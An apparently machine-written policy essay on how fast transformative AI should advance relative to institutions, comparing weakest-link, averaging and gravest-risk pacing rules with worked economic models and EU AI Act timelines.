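# Which institution should set the pace of transformative AI?

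## The idea of pacing AI to institutions

Pacing AI to institutions is the proposal that AI should advance no faster than the institutions around it can adapt. It assumes that governments, the companies that build AI, or both by agreement can control the speed of progress, and the calls made in 2026 to slow AI have made that assumption a practical matter. Institutions here include legislatures, courts, security agencies, labour markets, the boards that license doctors and engineers, and the teams that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Because these adapt at very different speeds, anyone who wants to pace AI to institutions has to specify which ones they mean.

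Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the worry that technical capability grows exponentially while oversight advances linearly. *The Moral Check* (2026) traces the idea to work by Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change before the law is finished. For example, some current rules base a developer's duties on how much computing power was used to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models run, which a training threshold may not catch.

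Faster AI might make institutions faster too, which would close part of the gap by itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. People and institutions may not respond faster just because the technology advances faster, so AI could displace workers before they can retrain, and hurried officials could write restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. The paper also acknowledges that rapid progress could spur reform. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the cost of a transition plausibly rises with its speed, as some economists argue happened with the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing towns in the 2000s. If so, there is a case for slowing AI even where institutions would eventually catch up.

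### Pacing rules

A pacing rule sets how fast AI capability may advance, based on a measured condition. A simple example is "No new frontier model until inspectors have finished testing the last one."

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), works out what a good pacing rule looks like in theory. It models a regulator who acts for society and a firm that is scaling up a technology. The technology is either good or bad, and neither party knows which. Greater scale increases the benefits of a good technology and the harms of a bad one, which nobody can scale back down. The firm gains more than society does from the good outcome, or suffers less from the bad one, so it is more willing to take the risk. Both parties learn about the technology with each increase in scale, and also by waiting, because some side effects appear only with time.

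The resulting rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period *t*, the regulator sets a ceiling on the scale of the technology. A firm pays no penalty up to the ceiling and an infinite one above it, which amounts to a ban. The ceiling is the scale the regulator would choose if she ran the technology herself with her own information, and she adjusts it as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, within their model, no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however much its appetite for risk differs from society's. They also prove, for a finite set of technology levels, that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

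Koh and Sanguanmoo bring institutions into their model through an extension, in which a bad technology can turn good as laws, safety research or vaccines catch up with it. This happens at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the technology's scale. The rate falls, or at least does not rise, as *l* grows, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. Waiting then gives the regulator time to learn and allows the mitigating work to get done. An adaptive speed limit remains the best policy. But λ combines all of society's efforts into one rate, so it does not distinguish a court's contribution from a cyber-defence agency's. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should lie and who should set them.

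A pacing rule also governs only speed. Safeguards that grow as fast as capability still fail if they were too weak at the start, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes about institutional adaptation in general. An agency that is three years behind and keeps pace from now on stays three years behind. So a pacing rule needs either a period for safeguards to catch up or some assurance that they are strong enough at the start.

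### What it means for an institution to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or its diffusion, meaning how widely it is available. Climate policy similarly distinguishes mitigation, which cuts emissions, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from the warming that still occurs.

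The running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to a company's staff to get at sensitive files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details (avoidance). It can train people to spot the emails and let very few of them open the files (defence). Or it can plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gains less (remedy). An institution can take such measures before the harm begins or wait until after. People adapt to some extent without planning, but planning helps. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because pedestrians grew more careful, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

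Institutions can be compared by how quickly they adjust to a capability step, which is a fixed increment of AI capability. An institution's adaptation time is how long it takes to adjust to one step well enough to do its job again. Its adaptation rate is the inverse, the number of steps it can adjust to per year. If a labour market took eight years to adjust to a step and a cyber-defence agency took six months (both figures are invented), their adaptation rates would be 0.125 and 2 steps a year, so the agency would adapt sixteen times as fast.

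One has to stipulate what counts as a step in AI progress, and this is hard to do well. Training compute is easy to count but misses improvements in algorithms. Benchmark scores reflect those improvements but depend on which benchmarks one picks. The same step also affects institutions differently. A model that suddenly becomes good at finding software flaws transforms the work of a cyber-defence agency but hardly affects a family court. An institution's adaptation time therefore means little unless one specifies what it is adapting to.

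The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler ranked institutions by speed in their book *Revolutionary Wealth* (2006), and a column that September in Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia public-affairs publication, listed the speeds. In their ranking, innovative companies move at 100 miles an hour, civil society at 90, the family at 60, labour unions at 30, government bureaucracies and regulators at 20, school systems at 10, intergovernmental organisations at 5, political institutions at 3, and the law at 1. Nobody measured these speeds, but they illustrate why "keep pace with institutions" is ambiguous. It could mean matching the slowest of the nine, at 1 mile an hour, or their average, at about 35.

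Alvin Toffler also did not want everything to move at one speed. In the interview that strategy+business published as *Alvin Toffler*, he said that some mismatch of speeds is necessary for competition and innovation, and that only too much of it is dangerous. He added that whenever a company synchronises two operations, it puts others out of step. Similarly, slowing AI to the speed of the courts would put it out of step with the businesses waiting to use it.

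### The "adaptive limit" argument of 2023

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, made an early attempt to derive a pace for AI from the timescales of institutions. Nardo posted it on 4 April 2023, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety. The argument has five steps:

1. There is an adaptive limit, a maximum rate at which the economy can adapt to new technology.
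2. Going faster than the limit brings, in general, no social or economic benefit.
3. Going faster brings serious risks and costs.
4. AI is already growing faster than the limit.
5. So AI should grow more slowly.

The first two steps assume that the economy adjusts slowly. A new chatbot makes workers more productive, firms then cut prices or expand, wages and hiring shift, new industries become viable, and after some years people are better off. But prices are sticky and employees have contracts, so the gains don't arrive until the economy approaches its new equilibrium. For the third step, Nardo mostly points to harms that others had described, from unemployment and fraud to extinction. The evidence for the fourth is that GPT-4 appeared, inside Microsoft's Bing, about three months after ChatGPT.

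Nardo's "rough intuition" is that society takes 5 to 10 years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT. The estimate is based on a handful of durations: students spend 3 to 6 years at university, employees change jobs every 5 to 10 years, politicians face re-election on a similar timescale, companies can survive for 5 to 10 years in an economy that no longer suits them, and big government projects take 2 to 10 years. Nardo concludes that OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until some time between 2028 and 2033 without any loss of social benefit.

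The recommended limit is 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, an order of magnitude being a tenfold increase. Applied to the computing power used in the largest training runs, that means growth by a factor of 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58, or 58% a year, and a doubling about every 18 months. The cap in year *y* follows

log₁₀(maximum training compute) = 24 + 0.2 × (*y* − 2022),

with compute counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 of them, and the cap reaches that level in late March 2029. Actual growth at the time was about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, enough for a 100,000-fold increase in ten years. Under the cap the same increase takes twenty-five.

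Nardo credits the 0.2 figure to Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI; it did not come from the list of durations. A companion post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, was online by 31 March and deliberately gave no "specific justification" for the number. Its purpose was to give people with different reasons a shared goal, as the 2°C target does for the climate. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compute grows tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten, so the cap fits the 5-to-10-year estimate if a capability step is one to two orders of magnitude of compute. But Nardo never gives the step a size. The agreement between 2029 and the range of 2028 to 2033 is also fragile, because it depends on starting the line in January 2022. If the line starts a year later, after another year of growth at the actual rate, GPT-4 becomes permissible in 2027.

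The larger weakness is that the argument treats different kinds of institutions as one. The length of a degree is the time it takes to train one person, an electoral term is the gap between chances to change course, and the survival of an unfit company measures how long a failure to adapt can last. None of these is an adaptation time, yet Nardo merges them by eye into a single range for "the economy". The argument needs to identify the binding constraint, the institution whose limit determines the best pace, so that only relaxing that limit would permit a faster one. The post doesn't establish whether shorter degrees or more frequent elections would raise the limit. It comes closest with a remark that automation is delayed by the slow process of firing people. In the comments, a reply defending the post names democracy instead, on the grounds that it corrects its errors over 5 to 10 years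 and economic shocks must stay below that rate.

The main objection in those comments was that adopters can skip generations of a technology. One reader argued that although GPT-4 may have come only months after ChatGPT, its effects would be larger and would unfold over the same several years, and firms would avoid the expense of first reorganising around a weaker tool. Another reader compared this to countries that skipped landlines. *Developing countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones* (Ritchie, 2026) describes that pattern, which development economists call leapfrogging. If the objection holds, an institution may need hardly more time to adapt to two capability steps than to one, and a cap that gives each step its own waiting period is too tight.

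Nardo replied that there is still a maximum rate at which a society can fix the problems a new technology brings, and that latecomers to industrialisation could copy the solutions along with the machines, while countries at the frontier had nobody to copy. Nardo guessed that ChatGPT would move perhaps 10% of labour into different work and GPT-4 a further 4%, and that spreading this over 5 to 10 years is better than doing it in three months. The reply is reasonable about shocks, but it concedes part of the objection. If 10% takes 5 to 10 years, then at that rate 4% takes 2 to 4, so the second step does not need a full period of its own.

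Leapfrogging also has limits. Newer technology sometimes depends on older infrastructure. The Technium, a technology blog, quotes *The Economist* on call centres in Kenya that paid more than ten times as much per unit of bandwidth as their Indian rivals, because India had laid better cable. And only those who choose when to adopt a technology can skip it. A firm can ignore a mediocre chatbot and wait for a good one, but a hospital has to deal with the attacks that the mediocre one makes possible in the meantime.

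### Gatekeeping and protective institutions

That difference divides the institutions into two kinds. A gatekeeping institution, such as a medicines regulator, is one whose approval people need before they may use AI for some purpose. Suppose a company uses AI to design a drug, and the regulator needs ten years to learn how to judge drugs of that sort. Patients wait ten years for a treatment that might have helped them, and some may die waiting. The useful reform is to speed up the regulator. Slowing AI down to match it would protect nobody from the drug, which already stays off the market until the regulator approves it.

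The size of such losses is uncertain. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, the economist Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired a French government commission on AI, estimates that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. By his estimate, France's national income would be €250 to €400 billion higher at the end of that decade. He fears that governments, regulators and schools will adapt too slowly for the gains to arrive. His concern goes beyond gatekeepers, but they can cause the same harm by delaying or preventing benefits.

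A protective institution, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, must respond to harms it did not consent to. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a "patch wave", as The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Skilled people with AI tools can find hidden flaws in software at scale, and each flaw they find needs an update. In the passages Computer Weekly quotes, Whitehouse expects a rush of updates across open-source and commercial software. Attackers can get into an organisation's systems until it installs them.

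Defenders have less and less time to act. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* cites reports that these models cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours. The advisory adds that the same ability could help developers fix bugs sooner, so AI may also help protective institutions adapt faster. But attackers don't need the agency's permission, and people are exposed for as long as defenders lag. In this case, slowing frontier AI does improve safety, at least where attackers depend on frontier models for their tools.

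If an institution takes ten years to adapt, people wait ten years in one case and are exposed for ten years in the other. Some institutions will belong partly to both cases. A medical board controls who may practise, but patients can describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home. When people can bypass a gatekeeper, its slowness leaves them exposed too.

Three rules could turn institutions' different adaptation rates into a single pace for AI. The weakest-link rule uses the rate of the slowest relevant institution. The weighted-average rule uses the mean of the institutions' rates, weighted by importance. The gravest-risk rule uses the rate of whichever institution guards against the worst or least reversible harm.

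## Three rules for combining institutional speeds

The three rules are easiest to compare as formulas. Let *a*ᵢ be the adaptation rate of institution *i*, in capability steps a year, and let *r* be the pace of AI in the same unit. The rules are:

- Weakest-link rule: *r* = min(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).
- Weighted-average rule: *r* = *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ, where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.
- Gravest-risk rule: *r* = *a*ₖ, where *k* is the institution that guards against the gravest harm.

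In an invented example, five institutions of equal weight have adaptation times of 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Later sections cover real adaptation times. The five adaptation rates are 1, 0.25, 0.167, 0.125 and 0.1 steps a year. The weakest-link rule gives a pace of 0.10, or one step every ten years. The weighted-average rule gives 0.33, or about one step every three years. The gravest-risk rule could give any of the five rates, depending on which institution guards against the gravest harm.

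The figure of 0.33 comes from averaging the five institutions' rates. Averaging their times instead gives 5.8 years per step, or 0.17 steps a year. Either figure could reasonably be called their average speed, though the first is nearly twice the second. Similarly, a driver who covers 30 miles at 30 miles an hour and another 30 miles at 60 averages 40 miles an hour over the trip, although the mean of the two speeds is 45. The one-year institution accounts for about 61% of the summed rates but only 3% of the summed times. Anyone who proposes to pace AI to the average institution therefore has to specify which average they mean.

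### One formula for the averages and the minimum

The averages and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

*M*ₚ = (*w*₁*a*₁^*p* + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the rates. Setting *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, found by averaging the times and converting the result back to a rate.

The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0, it tends to the geometric mean, which is the product of the rates, each raised to the power of its weight. This follows because *a*^*p* is approximately 1 + *p* ln *a* for small *p*.

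As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result tends to the minimum. Factoring the lowest rate out of the bracket leaves terms that each contain the ratio of an institution's rate to the lowest rate, raised to the power *p*. For every faster institution this ratio is above 1, so its term tends to zero. This leaves only the slowest institution's weight, which tends to 1 when raised to the power 1/*p*.

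The number *p* measures how far a fast institution can make up for a slow one. The table illustrates this with the effect of doubling the adaptation rate of either the fastest or the slowest institution in the example. All paces are in steps per year.

| Rule | *p* | Pace | Pace if the fastest doubles its rate | Pace if the slowest doubles its rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.328 | 0.528 | 0.348 |
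| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

With the arithmetic mean, an improvement at the fastest institution raises the pace by 61%, while the same proportional improvement at the slowest raises it by 6%. With the minimum, only an improvement at the slowest institution raises the pace, and only until the eight-year institution becomes the slowest.

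Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another and here equals 1/(1 − *p*). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the case where this elasticity is below one (so *p* is negative) "weak links". Their inputs are tasks, and they find that slow ones hold back the whole economy even when machines do most of the others. In their model, automation accelerates growth over the next 75 years, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Their March 2026 draft is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change. Their estimates are for production, so they give no value of *p* for courts or security agencies.

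The gravest-risk rule fits the same formula if institution *k* gets all the weight, since the result is then *a*ₖ for every value of *p*. Designing a pacing rule therefore involves two separate choices: how much each institution counts and how far one can substitute for another. The formula can't determine either choice because it doesn't include the harm that follows when an institution falls behind.

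### Deriving the pace from harm

A simple optimisation adds the harm. Suppose that each extra step a year brings society a constant benefit *b*. Suppose also that when AI outpaces institution *i*, society loses (*c*ᵢ/2)(*r* − *a*ᵢ)², and that it loses nothing when the institution keeps up. The number *c*ᵢ measures how much harm comes from outpacing that institution. Because of the square, outpacing it by twice as much does four times the harm. The net benefit of a pace *r* is

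*br* − Σ (*c*ᵢ/2)(*r* − *a*ᵢ)²,

where the sum covers only the institutions that AI outpaces.

At the best pace, going slightly faster would add as much harm as benefit, so *b* = Σ *c*ᵢ(*r* − *a*ᵢ). Solving for *r* gives

*r** = (*b* + Σ *c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ) / Σ *c*ᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the outpaced institutions' rates, with the *c*ᵢ as weights, plus a premium of *b*/Σ *c*ᵢ for the benefits of speed. The premium makes it worth outpacing at least one institution slightly, since a very small gap does almost no harm.

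The formula requires knowing which institutions AI outpaces, but that depends on the pace the formula gives. The solution is to start with the slowest institution and add the next slowest until the next one can keep up. In the five-institution example, suppose *b* = 1 and every *c*ᵢ = 5. The slowest institution alone gives a pace of 0.3, which is also too fast for the eight-year institution, so that one must be added. The two together give 0.2125, which is too fast for the six-year institution. All three give 0.197, and the four-year institution, at 0.25, can keep up with that. The best pace is therefore 0.197, or about one step every five years. It is the sum of an average of 0.131 and a premium of 0.067, with a small difference due to rounding.

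The two fastest institutions do not affect this result. If the fastest one halved its adaptation time to six months, the best pace would remain 0.197, but the mean of all five rates would rise from 0.33 to 0.53. A mean over every institution includes spare capacity that protects nobody. Weighted averaging is right in this model only if it is limited to the institutions that cannot keep up and weights them by harm, not by prestige or budget.

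As outpacing institutions does more harm, the best pace falls towards the one set by the weakest-link rule. Raising every *c*ᵢ from 5 to 50 lowers the best pace from 0.197 to 0.12 steps a year, and raising them all to 500 lowers it to 0.102, by which point only the slowest institution remains in the sum. If every *c*ᵢ is instead 0.1, outpacing institutions does so little harm that the best pace is 2.33 steps a year, more than twice what the fastest institution can handle.

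The gravest-risk rule needs a correction. The rate of the institution that guards against the gravest harm makes sense as a ceiling on the pace, but the pace should be lower if the other institutions need it to be. If the harm from outpacing the eight-year institution grows without limit while every other *c*ᵢ stays at 5, the best pace falls from 0.197 towards 0.125, that institution's own rate. But if the one-year institution guards against the catastrophe, the best pace is still 0.197, since AI at that pace would not outpace the institution. The rule as stated would set a pace of 1, and AI would badly outpace the other four institutions.

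The next table gives the net benefit of each pace in the example, for milder harms (every *c*ᵢ = 5) and for harms ten times as severe.

| Pace | Steps a year | Net benefit, milder harms | Net benefit, severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.172 | 0.154 | −0.016 |
| Geometric mean | 0.220 | 0.154 | −0.443 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.328 | 0.014 | −2.82 |
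| Rate of the one-year institution | 1.000 | −6.08 | −69.8 |
| Best pace, milder harms | 0.197 | 0.158 | not applicable |
| Best pace, severe harms | 0.120 | not applicable | 0.110 |

With milder harms, the weakest-link rule loses about a third of the available benefit, while the harmonic and geometric means are nearly optimal. With severe harms, the weakest-link rule is nearly the best choice, and every average leaves society worse off than no progress at all. This asymmetry favours caution when nobody knows how severe the harms are, though how strongly depends on the numbers. When every *c*ᵢ is 0.1, the weakest-link rule loses more than 90% of the benefit.

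The slowness of gatekeeping institutions matters little to the calculation. It delays benefits but doesn't expose anyone to harm, so their *c*ᵢ is close to zero. If the ten-year institution in the example is a gatekeeper, the best pace with milder harms rises from 0.197 to 0.246. A faster gatekeeper would let more of each step's benefit reach people, which amounts to a larger *b*.

The model also leaves out backlogs. At 0.197 steps a year, AI advances almost four steps in twenty years, while the slowest institution adjusts to two. That institution would need another nineteen years to catch up. If harm depends on the size of the backlog, the loss after *t* years grows with *t*², while the benefit of the accumulated capability grows only with *t*. The longer a government plans to hold one pace, the closer the best pace comes to the pace set by the weakest-link rule. Leapfrogging would weaken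 this conclusion, because an institution that can skip a step has less to catch up on.

### The weakest link and the veto

The weakest-link rule comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer examined two alternatives, in which only the smallest contribution counts (weakest link) or only the largest (best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety may depend on its lowest point. If there are several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

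Varian applies the idea to teams of programmers and system administrators who keep a computer system running. Each person values a working system but finds effort costly. When reliability depends on the team's total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. When it depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, everyone matches the effort chosen by the person with the lowest ratio. Varian also shows that if people differ in their costs, a larger team makes the system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

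Similarly, adding institutions to the list can only slow the pace under the weakest-link rule. Adding a sixth institution with an adaptation time of 50 years to the example cuts the pace from 0.10 to 0.02, even if that institution is unimportant. The mean of the rates falls only from 0.33 to 0.28.

This effectively gives the slowest institution a veto over AI. An agency could hold up progress for everyone because it is incompetent or underfunded, or because its leaders dislike AI and deliberately delay it. The other institutions have no reason to improve, because nothing they do can raise the pace.

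A famous set of experiments shows how badly people can do when the group's result depends on its minimum. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students play a game of this kind for money. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, simultaneously and without talking. Each student's pay in a round was

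$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30, the highest possible amount, if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. But a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round, the experimenters normally announced only the group's lowest choice.

The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. Nobody gains from holding the others back, and everyone prefers the outcome in which all choose 7. Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what the others will do. In a group of fifteen, a student who chooses 7 is betting that the other fourteen will too.

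Two variations suggest remedies. When effort was free, 84% of the students chose the maximum straight away and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When students played in fixed pairs and effort cost the original amount, 90% reached the maximum within seven rounds. Pairs who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. For pacing AI, this suggests that governments should pay institutions' costs of adapting, keep the list of institutions short, and have the same few work together repeatedly. The payments would also have to continue. When the same large groups had to pay for effort again after the free rounds, 84% of the students had dropped to the minimum within five rounds.

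Unlike the students, agencies can talk to each other and publish their plans, which should make coordination easier. But some institutions may prefer slow AI, whereas all the students profited from a higher minimum. The experiment shows that a weakest-link group can fail even when everybody wants it to succeed, so it probably understates the trouble a hostile institution could cause.

Other evidence is more favorable to the rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that theory predicts the least free riding when the weakest link determines the outcome and the most when the best shot does. A contributor at the weakest link cannot leave the work to others, since nobody else's effort can replace theirs. Their experiments strongly confirmed this prediction when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time,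 they made what the 1989 published abstract calls "partial progress toward the theoretical ideal". Varian's model gives a reason for the difference. If people move in turn and can see each other's choices, they need not settle for less effort than the least motivated of them is willing to match. Institutions would come closer to this situation if they reported publicly on how far they had adapted.

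The least motivated institution may still match only a low level. Varian suggests using the law to raise it. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls short of it pays the others' costs if the system fails. Holding one party liable for every failure, whatever care it took, does not generally produce the right level of effort in a weakest-link system. A pacing agreement could copy the negligence rule by setting each institution a deadline for adapting and penalizing any that miss it.

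*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers a related result for countries, which have no court above them to impose penalties. It studies "weaker-link" goods, a milder case in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count, and shows that suitable arrangements can enforce themselves and leave the participants better off than if they acted separately. The paper examines leadership, as well as agreements that participants make before they know what position they will be in.

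These remedies work on institutions that could adapt faster if they tried. Some may be unable to do so at any reasonable price, for example because their work requires cases to arise and appeals to run their course. Neither deadlines nor money would remove their veto. The harm model handles them better by weighting each institution by how much damage follows when AI outpaces it. A slow institution with a small *c*ᵢ then has little influence on the pace, and one with a large *c*ᵢ has a veto because outpacing it would endanger people.

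### Averages and fatal gaps

An average can hide how far a critical institution falls behind. If AI in the example advances at the institutions' mean rate of 0.33 steps a year, it outpaces four of the five, and the slowest falls 2.3 steps further behind every decade. If that slowest institution is supposed to stop people from making dangerous pathogens, it does not help that another one adapts ten times as fast.

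*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an economic reason to worry about such gaps. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, because large gains arrive only after machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. But weak links may also bring the risks forward, because damage to a single link can cause great harm. In Jones's examples, a bad actor uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an attacker looks for the least protected target, so the average level of protection does not show how great the danger is.

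Averaging can be defended because institutions sometimes cover for each other. If a benefits office quickly pays people who lose their jobs to AI, a slow retraining system does less harm. If companies fix their software promptly, fewer victims need the courts. Averaging is also reasonable when the harms are small and money can repair them, because a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. The right value of *p* therefore probably differs between groups of institutions. A government could average over the institutions that deal with unemployment while requiring every institution responsible for biological security to keep up.

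An average also creates different incentives from the minimum, because every institution's improvement raises the pace a little. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran a second series of experiments in which pay depended on the group's median effort. Effort did not collapse, but Crawford reports that nearly every group converged within five or ten rounds on its starting median, so groups that started low tended to stay low. The parallel with pacing is loose, because most versions of the game also penalised students for straying from the median.

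### The gravest risk and who ranks it

The closest ancestor of the gravest-risk rule is an investment rule that A. D. Roy published in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, July 1952). The investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster. *Comment* (2009), a note on Roy's principle, describes its objective as economic survival. In Harry Markowitz's better-known approach, the investor maximises expected utility, which weighs all possible outcomes against each other.

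The investor picks a disaster level *d* and minimises the probability that the return falls below it. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, this means choosing the portfolio with the highest (*μ* − *d*)/*σ*. Suppose that disaster means losing more than 1%, that portfolio A returns 7% on average with a standard deviation of 5%, and that portfolio B returns 12% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. A scores 1.6 and B scores 0.65, so their chances of disaster are about 5% and 26%. The safety-first investor chooses A despite its lower average return.

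If every capability step adds some chance of catastrophe, applying the principle literally to AI would mean stopping altogether. Even in finance, minimising the chance of disaster is only part of the problem. *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) includes two constraints, one of which is that expected final wealth must not be less than the disaster level. A workable version for AI would set a tolerable probability of catastrophe and allow the fastest pace that stays within it. The gravest-risk rule is a rough substitute for this calculation. It assumes that the danger stays tolerable as long as the institution guarding against it keeps up, which is true only if that institution was already doing its job well.

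People also disagree about which harm is the gravest, and the pace can depend heavily on the answer. In the example, AI moves ten times slower if the gravest harm belongs to the ten-year institution rather than the one-year institution. A minister who fears cyberattacks and one who fears mass unemployment could both claim to follow the gravest-risk rule and demand very different paces. Both would also have an incentive to exaggerate the harm they fear, because only the gravest harm counts.

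The harm model reduces this problem because it needs no ranking. The expected loss is proportional to each *c*ᵢ, so an uncertain *c*ᵢ can be replaced with its expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that outpacing the eight-year institution is a hundred times as harmful as outpacing any of the others, and a 90% chance that it is equally harmful. Its *c*ᵢ is then 500 or 5, with an expected value of 54.5. The best pace is 0.140, compared with 0.197 if everyone were sure that the danger was ordinary and 0.127 if everyone were sure that it was extreme. A 10% chance of extreme danger thus moves the pace about four-fifths of the way to the cautious figure. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may therefore agree on roughly the same pace, as long as they accept that it is possible and would be very bad. They could still disagree about how bad it would be, and the model cannot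 resolve that disagreement.

The rule may also neglect many smaller harms by focusing on one catastrophe. If the institution that guards against the worst harm is fast, the rule allows a pace at which workers, courts and patients all suffer, and their combined losses could exceed the benefits of speed. The row for the one-year institution in the table of net benefits shows this, with a far larger loss than under any average.

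Safety-first methods can deal with this by ranking the objectives. *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) proposes "lexicographic safety first" as an alternative to expected utility for describing how poor farmers decide. Under this rule, a farmer considers higher returns only after making sure of avoiding disaster. For AI, a government would first rule out any pace faster than the institution guarding against catastrophe can handle. Within that limit, it would choose the pace that best balances the benefits of speed against the smaller harms. The harm model gives the same answer when one *c*ᵢ becomes very large.

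## Legislatures and the bodies that put laws into effect

Legislatures mostly serve to protect people. Companies may sell an AI system unless a law forbids it, so people remain exposed to its harms until a law takes effect. Before that happens, someone must notice the problem, officials must draft a bill, the legislature must pass it, other bodies must write detailed rules and technical standards, and an authority must start enforcing them.

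The European Union's AI Act has been through most of these stages, and the EU publishes the dates. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The table covers the rules for high-risk systems.

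| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | White paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | 14 months |
| Passage | Proposal, April 2021 | Adoption, June 2024 | 38 months |
| Technical standards | Request, May 2023 | First standard, October 2026 | 41 months, with the rest unfinished |
| Preparation for enforcement | Entry into force, August 2024 | Duties apply, December 2027 and August 2028 | 40 and 48 months |
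| Proposal to full effect | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 months |

The stages overlap, so their lengths add up to more than the total time. The standards bodies took longer to produce their first standard than the politicians took to pass the Act.

The table leaves out the first stage because nobody records when a legislature notices a problem. General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, provide the closest thing to a measurement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then added a chapter on such models during the negotiations. The chapter's duties have applied since August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT counts as one capability step and lawmakers had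 adapted to it once the duties applied, their adaptation time was 2.7 years and their adaptation rate was about 0.37 steps a year.

That estimate is probably too low, because a bill was already under negotiation when ChatGPT arrived and lawmakers could skip the drafting stage. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and counting to that date gives 4.7 years. Neither figure measures whether the duties work.

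### Why the high-risk duties came late

The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms. The European Commission explains that harmonised standards translate these duties into technical specifications. Authorities presume that a company following the standards complies with the law. A company can comply without them, but it must then decide for itself how accurate a system must be, or how much human oversight is enough, and the authorities may disagree.

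The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European technical standards. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a revised request gave them more time. Official documents differ on whether the new deadline was August 2025 or August 2026, but the bodies missed both dates, since only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal, so companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the quality management requirement.

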